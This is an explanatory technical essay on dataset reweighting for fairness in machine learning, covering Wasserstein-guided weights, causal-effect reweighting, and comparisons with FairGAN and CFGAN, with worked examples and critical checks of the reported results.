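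Without the Lipschitz condition, the critic could make the difference as large as it liked by multiplying all its scores. Early Wasserstein networks prevented this by clipping the critic's parameters to a small range. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) introduced the gradient penalty that Zhao and colleagues use. During training, the critic pays a cost of

β · average of (‖∇D(x̃)‖ − 1)²,

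where D is the critic, ∇D is its slope with respect to its input, β sets the strength of the penalty, and x̃ is a random point on the line between two random records, one from each group. A differentiable function is 1-Lipschitz exactly when its slope never exceeds 1. The penalty discourages smaller slopes too, because the best possible critic has a slope of exactly 1 along the lines that join records paired by the cheapest way of moving the mass.

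The gradient penalty enforces the condition only approximately, and the random points add noise. Gu and colleagues later switched to spectral normalisation, which divides each layer's parameter matrix by the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. On a set of office and household images, the switch raised average accuracy over three runs from 81.2% to 81.8% and lowered the standard deviation from 0.7 to 0.3 points. Zhao and colleagues kept the gradient penalty but concede that a critic trained this way may fail to estimate the Wasserstein distance correctly.

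### The training loop and its constraints

The critic works on embeddings, because distances are easier to estimate among a few hundred numbers than among the pixels of a photograph. A network called the feature extractor produces the embeddings, and the classifier makes its predictions from them. Training repeats four steps:

1. Train the extractor and the classifier for a few steps on the weighted loss.
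2. Hold both fixed and compute the embeddings of the records.
3. Give all majority records equal weight and train the critic to score the majority high and the minority low.
4. Hold the critic fixed and choose the majority weights that make the majority's weighted average score as low as possible.

With m majority and n minority records, the weights must satisfy these conditions:

- Every minority record has a weight of 1.
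- The majority weights are non-negative and add up to n, so both groups have the same total weight.
- The majority weights satisfy Σ(wᵢ − n/m)² ≤ T·n, where n/m is their average. T sets the weight budget.

Unlike Kamiran and Calders' formula, the second condition corrects representation bias: even a minority of 10% has half of the total weight.

Zhao and colleagues reweight only the majority because reweighting the minority as well made little difference. They compared the options on a CelebA sample with 70% men. The estimated distance between the groups was 0.23 when they reweighted only the men, 0.17 when they alternated between the two groups, and 1.29 when they reweighted only the women. Reweighting the men probably works better than reweighting the women because the larger group contains more kinds of record. Weights can give more influence to the men who resemble the women in the sample,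 but they cannot make the photographs of women cover everything found in the photographs of men.

They also report a distance of 15.87 before reweighting. This figure comes from a separate extractor trained without weights, so the fall to 0.23 reflects changes in both the embeddings and the weights. Multiplying all the embeddings by ten would multiply the distance by ten without changing how well the groups match.

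### Solving for the weights

Once the critic is fixed, each majority record has a score dᵢ, and the task is to minimise Σwᵢdᵢ, which is linear in the weights. Without a budget, all the weight would again go to a single record, here the one with the lowest score. The solution is also simple with a budget.

It is easiest to see with weights that average 1, as in the method of Gu and colleagues. The conditions are then Σwᵢ = m and Σ(wᵢ − 1)² ≤ T·m. Write each weight as wᵢ = 1 + vᵢ. Since the vᵢ add up to zero,

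Σwᵢdᵢ = Σdᵢ + Σvᵢ(dᵢ − mean d).

The first term does not depend on the weights. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second term is smallest for a given Σvᵢ² when each vᵢ is a negative multiple of dᵢ − mean d, so vᵢ = −c(dᵢ − mean d) for some positive c. Using the whole budget means that c²·m·sd(d)² = T·m, where sd(d) is the standard deviation of the scores. This gives c = √T/sd(d), and the solution is

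w = 1 − √T · (d − mean d) / sd(d).

A record whose score is one standard deviation below the mean gets a weight of 1 + √T. The majority's weighted average score falls by √T·sd(d).

The formula holds if no weight is negative, which requires that no score be more than 1/√T standard deviations above the mean. Otherwise, the solution is a straight line cut off at zero, w = max(0, a − b·d), with a and b chosen to satisfy the total and the budget. Both papers use a general-purpose solver, and Gu and colleagues split larger training sets into groups of roughly 20,000 images to keep the computation manageable. Sorting the scores would be enough to find the solution, because the cut-off always gives zero weight to the highest scores.

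The table applies this solution to the five men above, with hours as the critic's score.

| T | Weights at 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50 hours | Men's weighted average (hours) | Wasserstein distance from the women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 40.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.25 | 1.71, 1.35, 1, 0.65, 0.29 | 36.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0 | 35.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2.58, 1.67, 0.75, 0, 0 | 33.2 | 3.8 |

With T = 0.5 the men's average equals the women's, so this critic detects no difference, although the two distributions still differ. With T = 1 the men's average falls below the women's and the distance grows again. The best weights are 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0, which reduce the distance to 1.0 and would satisfy a limit of 0.4. Finding them would require training a new critic on the weighted men and repeating the weight step several times, as the algorithm of Ozery-Flato and colleagues does. Gu and colleagues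 make only one pass per update to save computation, and say that this works well enough. Zhao and colleagues describe the same procedure. In a single pass, T acts as a step size as well as a limit, so a larger T can make the match worse.

Both papers set this parameter to 5, but the two settings are not equivalent. The majority weights of Zhao and colleagues average n/m instead of 1. Write r for n/m, and their solution is

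w = r − √(T·r) · (d − mean d) / sd(d).

Rescaling the weights to average 1 changes their budget to T·m/n, which is 11.7 with 70% men and 45 with 90% men.

Zhao and colleagues introduced the budget because zero weights lose information, but values this large don't prevent zero weights. If the critic's scores follow a bell curve, a budget of 11.7 gives about 86% of the men zero weight, and a budget of 5 gives about 72% zero weight. If the highest score is three standard deviations above the mean, the budget must be below 0.11 to keep every weight positive. Zhao and colleagues found that their results on CelebA and Adult changed little with T.

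### From similar embeddings to similar predictions

The classifier sees only the embedding, so groups with similar embeddings should receive similar predictions. Zhao and colleagues prove a version of this. Call a classifier K-Lipschitz if moving an embedding by a distance δ changes the prediction by at most K·δ. Let μ and ν be the distributions of embeddings in the weighted majority and in the minority. The claim is that

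W(predictions under μ, predictions under ν) ≤ K · W(μ, ν).

The proof uses the duality formula twice. If f is any 1-Lipschitz function of the prediction, applying the classifier and then f gives a function of the embedding that changes by at most K·δ over a distance δ. Dividing this function by K gives a 1-Lipschitz function of the embedding, whose averages over the two groups differ by at most W(μ, ν) by duality. The averages of f itself then differ by at most K·W(μ, ν). Since this holds for every f, duality also implies that the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' predictions is at most K·W(μ, ν).

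For yes-or-no predictions, the left-hand side is the demographic parity gap. If a classifier accepts 60% of one group and 30% of the other, then 30% of the mass has to move from 1 to 0, a distance of 1. The parity gap is therefore at most K·W(μ, ν), and is zero if the embedding distributions match exactly. In *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*, Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025) prove a related equality for the Wasserstein distance between the joint distribution of prediction and protected attribute and the product of their marginals. This distance is a weighted sum of the parity gaps. They use the result to train the representations and do not weight records.

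The bound's usefulness depends on K. A classifier that jumps from 0 to 1 at a boundary is not Lipschitz over the whole embedding space, because points on opposite sides of the boundary can be arbitrarily close. Zhao and colleagues therefore consider only the records in the dataset, so K is one divided by the smallest distance between two embeddings that receive different predictions. This K exists for any finite dataset but may be very large. Since a parity gap can never exceed 1, the reported Wasserstein distance of 0.23 gives an informative bound only if K is below 4.3, which requires all pairs of photographs with different predictions to be more than 0.23 apart. If the closest such pair is 0.01 apart, K is 100 and the bound is 23.

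The bound also need not hold for new data, because a new applicant may be closer to the boundary than anyone in the training set. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not generalise without a further assumption about new records. The bound covers the majority group as weighted, whereas the classifier will be used on people without weights. Evidence that the method works on new people therefore has to come from experiments.

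### Parity and accuracy in the experiments

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on CelebA, Adult and German Credit, with sex as the protected attribute. On CelebA, the task was to recognise whether a person was wearing a hat. They drew three samples, with 70%, 80% and 90% men, and kept the share of people in hats at 30%. Each sample had 10,000 training and 2,000 test photographs. The extractor was ResNet-18, an image network pretrained on a large photo collection. They repeated each experiment five times with new random splits. The table compares their method with the same kind of network trained on unweighted data.

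| Dataset | Accuracy, unweighted (%) | Accuracy, weighted (%) | Parity gap, unweighted (points) | Parity gap, weighted (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, 70% men | 95.1 | 94.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| CelebA, 80% men | 95.3 | 95.3 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| CelebA, 90% men | 95.0 | 95.3 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Adult | 83.1 | 83.0 | 17.8 | 1.3 |
| German Credit | 70.1 | 70.0 | 15.4 | 1.1 |

The parity gap fell by at least four fifths in every row, and accuracy hardly changed. Adult is the most convincing case, because its unweighted gap was large and varied little between runs. On German Credit, by contrast, the unweighted gap had a standard error of 9.3 points. On CelebA, the unweighted gap was smallest in the sample with the fewest women, so the method had least to correct where the groups were most unequal in size.

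The apparent gain in overall accuracy for the sample with 90% men is doubtful. Zhao and colleagues report that weighting raised accuracy from 92.6% to 94.1% for women and lowered it from 95.6% to 95.1% for men. The reported overall accuracy of 95.3% with weights cannot be right, because neither group exceeds 95.1%. With nine men to every woman, the group figures imply 95.3% without weights and 95.0% with them, the reverse of the reported totals. The difference is small either way, and the improvement for women is the more useful result.

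The method can also handle more than two groups by choosing one as the reference and reweighting the others towards it in turn. Zhao and colleagues tried this with race on the Adult dataset, using Asian and Pacific Islander people as the reference group. The parity gap between White and Black people fell from 15.1 to 1.7 points, and accuracy fell from 83.1% to 82.8%.

### Comparison with other weights and adversaries

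The improvement must come from choosing which men get more weight, because equalizing the total weights of men and women did not reduce the parity gap on Adult. One comparison method equalized them by giving every man the same reduced weight, and the gap rose from 17.8 to 21.0 points. Dropping men at random and duplicating women also left it slightly larger.

Four more elaborate methods took part in the comparison:

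- Adaptive sensitive reweighting gives records weights according to how well their labels seem to agree with an unobserved, unbiased labelling. It retrains the model until the weights settle, which makes it slow.
- Wasserstein fair classification adjusts the predictions so that their distribution is the same in each group.
- The fair adversarial discriminative model trains an encoder to hide the protected attribute, much like the encoders in the first section.
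- Fairness with adaptive weights gives more weight to records that the classifier gets wrong.

The results on Adult were as follows. The error-rate gaps are absolute sizes, under the labels that Zhao and colleagues use.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Parity gap | Gap labelled false positive | Gap labelled false negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 83.1 | 17.8 | 17.0 | 6.1 |
| Same weight for all men | 82.5 | 21.0 | 2.3 | 12.1 |
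| Adaptive sensitive reweighting | 81.6 | 0.4 | 27.2 | 2.3 |
| Wasserstein fair classification | 81.8 | 2.5 | 9.8 | 22.4 |
| Fair adversarial discriminative model | 82.4 | 5.7 | 8.7 | 3.2 |
| Fairness with adaptive weights | 81.2 | 1.7 | 8.5 | 4.0 |
| Wasserstein-guided weights | 83.0 | 1.3 | 10.5 | 7.2 |

Adaptive sensitive reweighting had the smallest parity gap, but lower accuracy and by far the largest gap in one of the error rates. Wasserstein-guided weights combined a small parity gap with the highest accuracy of the five fairness methods. On German Credit and all three CelebA samples, they had the smallest parity gap of any method. In the CelebA sample with 90% men, Wasserstein fair classification raised the parity gap from 1.9 to 7.9 points, and the adversarial encoder raised it to 27.2.

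Some of the competitors' numbers are uncertain. In *Fairness with Adaptive Weights*, Chai and Wang (2022) report a parity gap on Adult of 15.5 points for their own method with a neural network and 17.1 with logistic regression, but Zhao and colleagues report 1.7 for the same method. The dataset alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the two papers report almost the same gap for adaptive sensitive reweighting (0.3 and 0.4). Chai and Wang argue that parity is an inadequate measure on its own because it ignores how often each group truly has the favourable label, so they had no particular reason to make this gap small.

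The weights of Chai and Wang have the same mathematical form as the Wasserstein-guided ones. Within each group, they maximise Σwᵢℓᵢ − αΣwᵢ², where ℓᵢ is the classifier's loss on record i and a larger α makes the weights more even. With a fixed total weight, the solution is

w = max(0, (ℓ − λ) / 2α),

where λ is set so that the weights have the required total. This is again a straight line cut off at zero. It rises with the classifier's loss, whereas the Wasserstein-guided weights fall as the critic's score rises. The first rule favours difficult records in each group, and the second favours majority records that resemble the minority.

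All these tests on tabular data used neural networks. Zhao and colleagues say that gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, would suit such data better, but they found no boosting method for representation bias to compare with. *OT-FairBoost* (2026) uses the Wasserstein distance in boosting, but it penalises the distance between the two groups' predictions rather than adjusting the record weights.

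### Error-rate gaps that remained

The improvement in parity did not carry over to error rates. On CelebA, the gap labelled "false positive" was between 17 and 23 points after weighting, and it grew in the sample with 80% men.

| CelebA sample | "False positive" gap, unweighted | "False positive" gap, weighted | "False negative" gap, unweighted | "False negative" gap, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
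| 70% men | 29.1 | 17.0 | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| 80% men | 16.0 | 22.2 | 10.3 | 9.0 |
| 90% men | 33.0 | 22.8 | 30.0 | 28.2 |

Wasserstein fair classification left smaller "false positive" gaps in all three samples, at 4.5, 4.0 and 17.7 points, although its parity gaps were much larger. On Adult, Wasserstein-guided weights narrowed one error-rate gap from 17.0 to 10.5 points and widened the other from 6.1 to 7.2. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which is expected because the critic never receives the true labels and so cannot compare men and women who have the same label.

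The paper may have swapped the terms "false positive" and "false negative". Its formulas list errors among people with label 1 first, and those are normally called false negatives. The results for adaptive sensitive reweighting on Adult also suggest a swap. Zhao and colleagues report gaps of 27.2 and 2.3 points in false positive and false negative rates, while Chai and Wang report the same gaps in true positive and true negative rates. Gaps in true positive and false negative rates are equal in size, so Chai and Wang's figures imply that the 27.2-point gap is in false negatives. If the terms are swapped, the gaps of 17 to 23 points on CelebA are differences in how often the classifier misses a hat.

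Even then, the numbers seem inconsistent. With 70% men, the unweighted classifier was right about 95% of the time for each sex. If 30% of each sex wore hats, the gap could be at most about 17 points, not 29, even if every mistake involved a person in a hat. Perhaps the test photographs had fewer hats than the training ones, or the table contains an error. The parity results do not have this problem, so they deserve more confidence than the error-rate results.

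### Which faces gained weight, and tests with noisy labels

In the CelebA photographs, the men with the lowest weights tended to have short hair and wear suits, while those with the highest weights tended to have longer hair. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the critic is working as intended, since men who look more like the women in the sample receive higher weights. It also shows that the "distance" between groups can depend largely on hairstyle and clothing. Giving more weight to long-haired people may well improve a hat classifier, but on another task the traits that bring men closer to women might be irrelevant to the prediction.

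Zhao and colleagues also tested the method with wrong labels. They corrupted a growing share of the labels in the CelebA sample with 90% men, split equally between the two groups. The parity gap stayed low throughout, and accuracy was about the same as without weights. Their explanation is that demographic parity concerns only the predictions. Wrong labels can influence the critic only indirectly, through the embeddings.

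This was a fairly easy test of parity, because the gap in this sample started at only 1.9 points. Random corruption also differs from prejudice, because it produces errors in both directions, while an employer who rejects qualified women produces errors in only one. However, if "half" refers to the number of wrong labels, the women's labels were nine times as likely to be wrong as the men's, which would make the test harder than it sounds.

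Zhao and colleagues used the same sample to compare the Wasserstein distance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which an ordinary discriminator estimates, and with maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the groups' averages over a fixed family of smooth functions. The Wasserstein distance gave better accuracy and a smaller parity gap than either, but not consistently smaller error-rate gaps. Gu and colleagues also found that it gave higher accuracy than the other two on their office and household images. They suggest that the Jensen–Shannon divergence is less suitable when the groups do not overlap, and that the usual forms of maximum mean discrepancy may miss complicated differences between high-dimensional embeddings.

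## Removing a causal effect of the protected attribute on the outcome

Measuring a parity gap does not show why two groups have different outcomes. Suppose an employer hires disabled applicants at a lower rate than other applicants. The employer may be prejudiced, disabled people may have had fewer chances to gain experience, or disabled applicants may be older on average and the employer may prefer younger staff. Disability causes the difference in the first two cases but not in the third.

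*Causal Fairness-Guided Dataset Reweighting using Neural Networks* (Zhao, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) presents a reweighting method that aims to remove only the protected attribute's causal effect on the outcome. A doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Fairness in Machine Learning through Reweighting* (2025), covers this method together with the Wasserstein-guided weights. Both methods use a critic and a weight budget, but the causal method's critic compares two predictions for the same people, with the protected attribute set to a different value in each.

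### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow for each direct influence, with no loops. The variables with arrows into a node are its parents. A structural causal model adds a function for each variable that computes the variable's value from its parents and noise. The noise represents all unrecorded influences.

The hiring example needs four variables: age, disability, working hours in the last job, and whether the applicant gets the job. Age influences disability and hiring, disability influences hours and hiring, and hours influence hiring. Suppose the numbers are as follows:

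- Half of the applicants are younger and half are older.
- 10% of the younger applicants and 30% of the older ones are disabled.
- 80% of non-disabled applicants and 50% of disabled applicants worked full time.
- The chance of getting the job is 20%, plus 30 points for full-time work, plus 16 points for younger applicants, minus 5 points for disabled applicants.

An intervention, written do(s = 1), sets the variable s to a chosen value, here 1, regardless of its usual causes. In the graph, the intervention deletes the arrows into s, and the variables that depend on s then take new values according to their own functions. This is different from selecting people who already have that value. A quarter of the disabled applicants are younger, but if an intervention made every applicant disabled, half of all applicants would still be younger.

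### Total, path-specific and counterfactual effects

The total effect is the change in the outcome when an intervention switches the protected attribute for everyone:

total effect = P(y = 1 | do(s = 1)) − P(y = 1 | do(s = 0)).

Let s = 1 mean "not disabled". If nobody were disabled, the employer would hire 20 + 0.8 × 30 + 0.5 × 16 = 52% of applicants. If everyone were disabled, it would hire 15 + 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 16 = 38%. The total effect is 14 percentage points.

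The employer hires 53% of non-disabled applicants and 34% of disabled applicants, a parity gap of 19 points. Age accounts for 5 of those points, because 56% of non-disabled applicants are younger, compared with 25% of disabled applicants. Inverse propensity weighting by age would remove these 5 points and leave the other 14.

If nothing influences the protected attribute and the records are a fair sample, the total effect equals the parity gap. Sex comes close to meeting these conditions. The parity gap on Adult is about 19.5 points, and two published estimates of the total effect are 18.5 and 19.4. The distinction matters more for attributes that other factors influence, such as disability or marital status.

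A path-specific effect includes only the influence along chosen arrows. To find the effect through working hours, we change the hours as if the applicant were not disabled, while the employer still treats the applicant as disabled. The hiring rate is then 15 + 24 + 8 = 47%, 9 points above the 38% for a fully disabled population. Changing only the employer's treatment gives 43%, a direct effect of 5 points.

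| Quantity | Points | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Parity gap | 19 | Disability and age |
| Total effect | 14 | Disability, by any path |
| Effect through hours | 9 | Disabled people's shorter hours |
| Direct effect | 5 | The employer's treatment of disability |

Lawyers often call the direct effect direct discrimination. Whether the effect through hours is also discrimination depends on whether the job really requires full-time experience, which no dataset can show. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) splits each observed gap into the same direct, indirect and spurious components, which would be 5, 9 and 5 points here.

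A counterfactual effect restricts the comparison to people with certain recorded characteristics. Suppose the 5-point penalty is an average of 0 points for younger applicants and 10 for older ones. The effect of disability is then 9 points among younger applicants and 19 among older ones, although the total effect is still 14. Similarly, the total effect can be zero even when two subgroups have equal and opposite effects.

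The characteristics can be so specific that they describe one person. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, inspired by the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, of a tax authority that predicts fraud. Income, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals 0.5, plus 0.2 for people who are not immigrants, plus noise. Bob is not an immigrant and has an income of 0.9, so his noise is 0.2. If he had been an immigrant, the same noise would have given him an income of 0.7. A model treats Bob fairly in this sense if it predicts the same risk of fraud for him and for an immigrant with an income of 0.7.

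### FairGAN and CFGAN

The method grew out of two networks that generate new data instead of weighting existing records. FairGAN, by Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2018), has one generator and two discriminators. The generator receives a sex and some random noise and produces the rest of an artificial person's record. One discriminator is trained to distinguish artificial records from real ones, and the other to distinguish artificial men from artificial women by their features and label. Because the features and label in real records reveal sex, the generator cannot fully fool both discriminators and has to trade realism against hiding sex.

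On the Adult dataset, the artificial data had a parity gap of 4.1 points, compared with 19.9 in the real data. A linear model could still predict sex from the artificial data with a balanced error rate of 38.6%, up from 15.4% on the real data. Using that model's predictions as decisions would produce a parity gap of about 23 points, by the relation between error rate and gap in the first section.

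Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) objected in *Achieving Causal Fairness through Generative Adversarial Networks* that FairGAN removes every association with sex, including those that sex does not cause. Their network, CFGAN, has two generators whose structure follows a causal graph. Each variable has a small sub-network that receives noise and the outputs of the variable's parents. The first generator imitates the real world. The second uses the same parameters and noise but fixes the protected attribute at 1 or 0, as an intervention would.

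CFGAN also has two discriminators. One compares the first generator's records with real ones, and the other compares the second generator's outcomes under do(s = 1) and do(s = 0). Training minimises the sum of the two adversarial objectives, with a factor λ that sets the importance of fairness. Because the generators share parameters, removing the effect in the second generator also removes it from the records the first one produces. On the Adult dataset, the total effect fell from 19.4 points to 1.0.

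Running two adversarial games at once makes training hard to keep stable, as *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* (2023) points out, and CFGAN has no theoretical guarantee of fairness.

A generator also makes copying errors. Xu and colleagues compared CFGAN with CausalGAN, which imitates a dataset's causal structure without making it fair. The chi-squared distance from the real data was 14,566 for CFGAN, 14,482 for CausalGAN and 41,931 for FairGAN. Because CFGAN's distance is so close to CausalGAN's, nearly all of it can be attributed to copying errors. Reweighting avoids these errors, because a dataset whose weights all equal 1 is the original dataset.

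### Two networks, a critic and the weights

Zhao, Broelemann and colleagues keep CFGAN's paired structure but generate no data. Their first network, F¹, has a sub-network for each variable with parents, trained to predict the variable from those parents. The second network, F², shares these sub-networks but sets the protected attribute s to 1 or 0, so it predicts two outcomes for each person k, ŷₖ(1) and ŷₖ(0).

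Ordinary supervised training takes the place of CFGAN's first discriminator. F¹ minimises the weighted prediction error

Σ wₖ · ℓ(record k, prediction for record k),

where ℓ is the squared error for continuous variables and the cross-entropy for categories. This keeps the networks consistent with the given graph. The weights and a critic D play the remaining contest:

min over w, max over D, of Σ wₖ [D(ŷₖ(1)) − D(ŷₖ(0))].

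The weights must be non-negative, add up to the number of records m, and satisfy Σ(wₖ − 1)² ≤ T·m. Training repeats four steps:

1. Hold the weights fixed and train F¹ on small batches of records. F² changes with it.
2. Use F² to predict every person's outcome with s = 1 and with s = 0.
3. Set all weights to 1 and train the critic, with a gradient penalty, to score the first set of predictions high and the second low.
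4. Hold the critic fixed, compute the difference dₖ = D(ŷₖ(1)) − D(ŷₖ(0)) for each person, and choose the weights that minimise Σ wₖdₖ within the limits.

The last step is the same linear problem as for the Wasserstein-guided weights, so the weight again decreases linearly as d rises, until it reaches zero. Zhao, Broelemann and colleagues update the networks twice for each update of the critic and train for 30 passes through the data. They set T to 1.5 because the remaining effect changed little when T was above 1.

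The rule favours people with the lowest d, which can be negative. This differs from the paper's description of the rule as favouring people whose outcome depends least on the protected attribute. For example, women whose predicted income would fall if they were men get more weight than women whose predicted income would not change. Because the objective has no stopping point at zero, a step can overshoot and reverse the effect.

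In the hiring example with different penalties by age, the effect is 9 points for younger applicants and 19 for older ones. Suppose the critic returns the predicted chance of getting the job. With T = 0.25, the weights are 1.5 for younger applicants and 0.5 for older ones, and the average effect falls from 14 to 11.5 points. With T = 1, the weights are 2 and 0, and the average is 9 points. A larger T makes no further difference, because the average can't be lower than the smaller of the two effects.

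The weights have not changed how the employer treats anyone. Older disabled applicants still face the same 19-point disadvantage, but the reweighted data contain no older applicants.

The networks that Zhao, Broelemann and colleagues describe seem to work this way. They leave out the noise, so F² can base a person's two predictions only on variables without parents in the graph. On Adult these are race, native country and age. Two people who match on all three should get the same weight, whatever their sex, education or income. Such weights change the mix of ages, races and native countries in the data, but not the relation between sex and income among people who match on all three. The total effect can then come close to zero only if the data include enough people for whom the predicted effect is close to zero or reversed.

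### Changes for single paths and subgroups

To remove indirect discrimination, F² uses two values of the protected attribute at once. The reference value is always 0, and the interventional value is 1 or 0. Sub-networks on the chosen paths receive the interventional value, and the rest receive the reference value. In the hiring example, the sub-network for hours would receive s = 1, and the sub-network for hiring would still receive s = 0. The critic and the weight step stay the same.

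The amount of indirect discrimination measured depends on which causal paths are counted. Zhao, Broelemann and colleagues count every path except the direct arrow. Xu and colleagues count only paths through marital status, and report no direct discrimination in the original Adult data. Under the broader definition, higher earnings due to more education contribute to indirect discrimination if sex influenced the education.

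For counterfactual fairness, F² uses only the records with the chosen characteristics, and m becomes the number of those records. CFGAN instead generates a complete record from noise, checks whether the record has the right characteristics, and then reuses the same noise under the intervention. This resembles the calculation for Bob, which reuses his noise of 0.2 to predict his income as an immigrant. A network without noise would predict 0.5, the same as for any other immigrant, instead of 0.7.

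The method therefore suits subgroups better than individuals. The experiments test only subgroups, using race and native country on Adult, and sex and age on COMPAS.

### Results on Adult and COMPAS

*Causal Fairness-Guided Dataset Reweighting using Neural Networks* compares the method with FairGAN, CFGAN and propensity weighting by logistic regression. The protected attribute is sex on Adult and race on COMPAS. Zhao, Broelemann and colleagues trained four classifiers on each version of the data: a support vector machine, a decision tree, a logistic regression and a random forest. The table shows the range of the four accuracies. "Distance" is the estimated Wasserstein distance from the original data.

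| Data | Adult: total effect (points) | Adult: distance | Adult: accuracy (%) | COMPAS: total effect (points) | COMPAS: distance | COMPAS: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.5 | 0 | 81.7–81.8 | 23.9 | 0 | 65.1–65.3 |
| Causal reweighting | 0.2 | 0.71 | 81.1–81.6 | 0.4 | 1.21 | 65.1 |
| CFGAN | 1.1 | 1.78 | 80.1–80.4 | 3.6 | 2.76 | 64.6–65.1 |
| Propensity weighting | 2.1 | 2.57 | 80.7–81.3 | 3.6 | 2.57 | 65.0–65.2 |
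| FairGAN | 0.2 | 5.21 | 79.8–80.8 | 0.8 | 3.24 | 64.2–64.5 |

Causal reweighting had the smallest total effect on both datasets and stayed closest to the original data. On Adult, the differences in distance are large compared with the standard errors over five runs. On COMPAS, the ranking is less certain because the other methods' standard errors are around 1.5.

Keeping real records doesn't by itself guarantee that the data stays close to the original. Propensity weighting also keeps them, but it ended up further from the original Adult data than CFGAN did, probably because propensity weights have no budget and can become extreme.

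The method also reduced indirect discrimination from 17.7 points to 0.1 on Adult and from 21.4 to 0.2 on COMPAS. In the two subgroups reported for each dataset, counterfactual effects fell from between 12.5 and 20.8 points to at most 0.4 after weighting.

Accuracy fell by less than a percentage point for every classifier. The small drop is less impressive on Adult, because guessing "below $50,000" for everyone is already right about 76% of the time, and the classifiers started only about 6 points above that. The standard errors of the accuracies are between one and three points, larger than most of the differences between methods.

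Causal reweighting's apparent advantage in accuracy over CFGAN may not be real. In their own paper, Xu and colleagues report accuracies of 81.2% to 81.3% for classifiers trained on CFGAN's Adult data, about the same as for causal reweighting. The accuracies on the original data are identical in the two papers for all four classifiers, although Xu and colleagues reduced every variable to two values and Zhao, Broelemann and colleagues say that they did not. For FairGAN, three of the four accuracies are exactly one point lower in the later paper and the fourth is the same, which looks more like a copying error than a new measurement.

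Both papers also report 65,123 records in Adult, which has 48,842. The difference of 16,281 is the size of the dataset's standard test file, so both papers' copies of the dataset probably include that file twice. A random split would then put some people's records in both the training and the test data.

### Does the effect disappear, and are later models fair?

The total effect figures are less reliable than the accuracy figures. Zhao, Broelemann and colleagues compute an effect by passing the predicted outcomes for s = 1 and s = 0 through their discriminator, normalising its output within each group and taking the difference. The weights are meant to make this discriminator fail, so a separately trained model would better estimate the remaining effect.

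The reported effects are also inconsistent with each other. A total effect is the average of the effects in all subgroups, weighted by their size. On the original Adult data, the reported effects are 12.5 points for White people from the United States and 12.7 for non-White people from the United States, and these two groups make up about 90% of the dataset. For the reported total effect of 18.5 points to be right, the effect among everyone else would have to be about 70 points, which is hardly credible.

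The evidence has a more serious gap because Zhao, Broelemann and colleagues measured the accuracy of the four classifiers but not their fairness. The CFGAN paper has the same gap. *FairGAN* contains a clear counterexample to the papers' reasoning that fair training data will produce fair models.

Besides the full method, Xu, Yuan and colleagues tested a naive version that generates realistic features and labels and then assigns each artificial person a sex at random. The table shows the gap in the data and in a linear support vector machine's predictions for real people.

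| Training data | Gap in the data (points) | Gap in predictions for real people (points) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real Adult data | 19.9 | 17.8 | 84.7 |
| Naive version | 0.3 | 15.8 | 83.4 |
| FairGAN | 4.1 | 4.6 | 82.2 |

The naive data, made by assigning sex at random, were almost perfectly fair by the usual measure, but a model trained on them was nearly as unfair as one trained on the real data. Random assignment removed the link between recorded sex and income but left the other features unchanged, and among real people those features still predict sex. FairGAN changed the features as well, and a model trained on its data was much fairer.

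Causal weights leave each person's sex unchanged in the data, so they may fail less badly. But the critic receives only predicted outcomes, and nothing in the method makes men's and women's features more alike. A small total effect in the weighted data is therefore weak evidence about the parity gap of a model later trained on that data.

### Who received the lowest weights

Zhao, Broelemann and colleagues found that when the protected attribute was sex, older people from European and Asian countries such as Germany and India tended to have the highest weights in the Adult dataset. Younger Black people from Caribbean countries such as Jamaica and Haiti tended to have the lowest, and White, middle-aged people born in the United States were in between.

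They also trained a small decision tree on age, race and native country to separate the top tenth of the weights from the bottom tenth. The tree assigned everyone aged 37 or under to the bottom tenth. It assigned everyone over 37 to the top tenth, except Black people aged 57 or under.

They interpret the low weights as belonging to the people whose predicted income would change most if their sex were changed from female to male. If so, the weights reduce the average disadvantage of women by giving less influence to the people for whom it is greatest. A Black woman from Jamaica, for example, would lose influence because she appears from the data to face more sex discrimination.

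This may harm people on the basis of a second protected attribute, race. Black people are already a minority in the dataset, and lower weights worsen the representation bias described at the beginning. With T = 1.5, some Black people may get a weight of zero, because the best weights under this budget are zero for about 39% of the records if the differences d follow a bell curve. Zhao, Broelemann and colleagues present the pattern as a way to understand where the bias lies, which is useful, but they report neither accuracy by race nor the effect of race on income in the weighted data.

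There are also reasons to doubt the interpretation. People from Jamaica and Haiti are a tiny part of the census sample, so the networks were trained on few examples of them. The importance of youth is puzzling too, because few people in their early twenties earn more than $50,000, so their probability of doing so is already close to zero and has little room to change.

A possible safeguard is to require each racial group to keep its original total weight. This condition is linear, so the same solver could handle it. The method could then shift weight among Black people but not from Black people to White people. The remaining effect of sex would probably be larger, since the method would have fewer ways to reduce the average.

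### When the causal graph is uncertain

All these results depend on the graph. Zhao, Broelemann and colleagues assume that it fully describes the relations between the variables, and do not model hidden causes. They describe the method assuming that an algorithm has learned the graph from the data, but they took both graphs in their experiments from earlier publications. They suggest making causal discovery part of the method in future.

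In the hiring example, if the employer's records did not include age, the effect of disability would appear to be 19 points instead of 14, and the method would target all 19 for removal. The direction of the arrows also matters. Long working hours can cause disability. If the arrow pointed from hours to disability, shorter hours would no longer be a consequence of disability, and the total effect would be only the direct 5 points.

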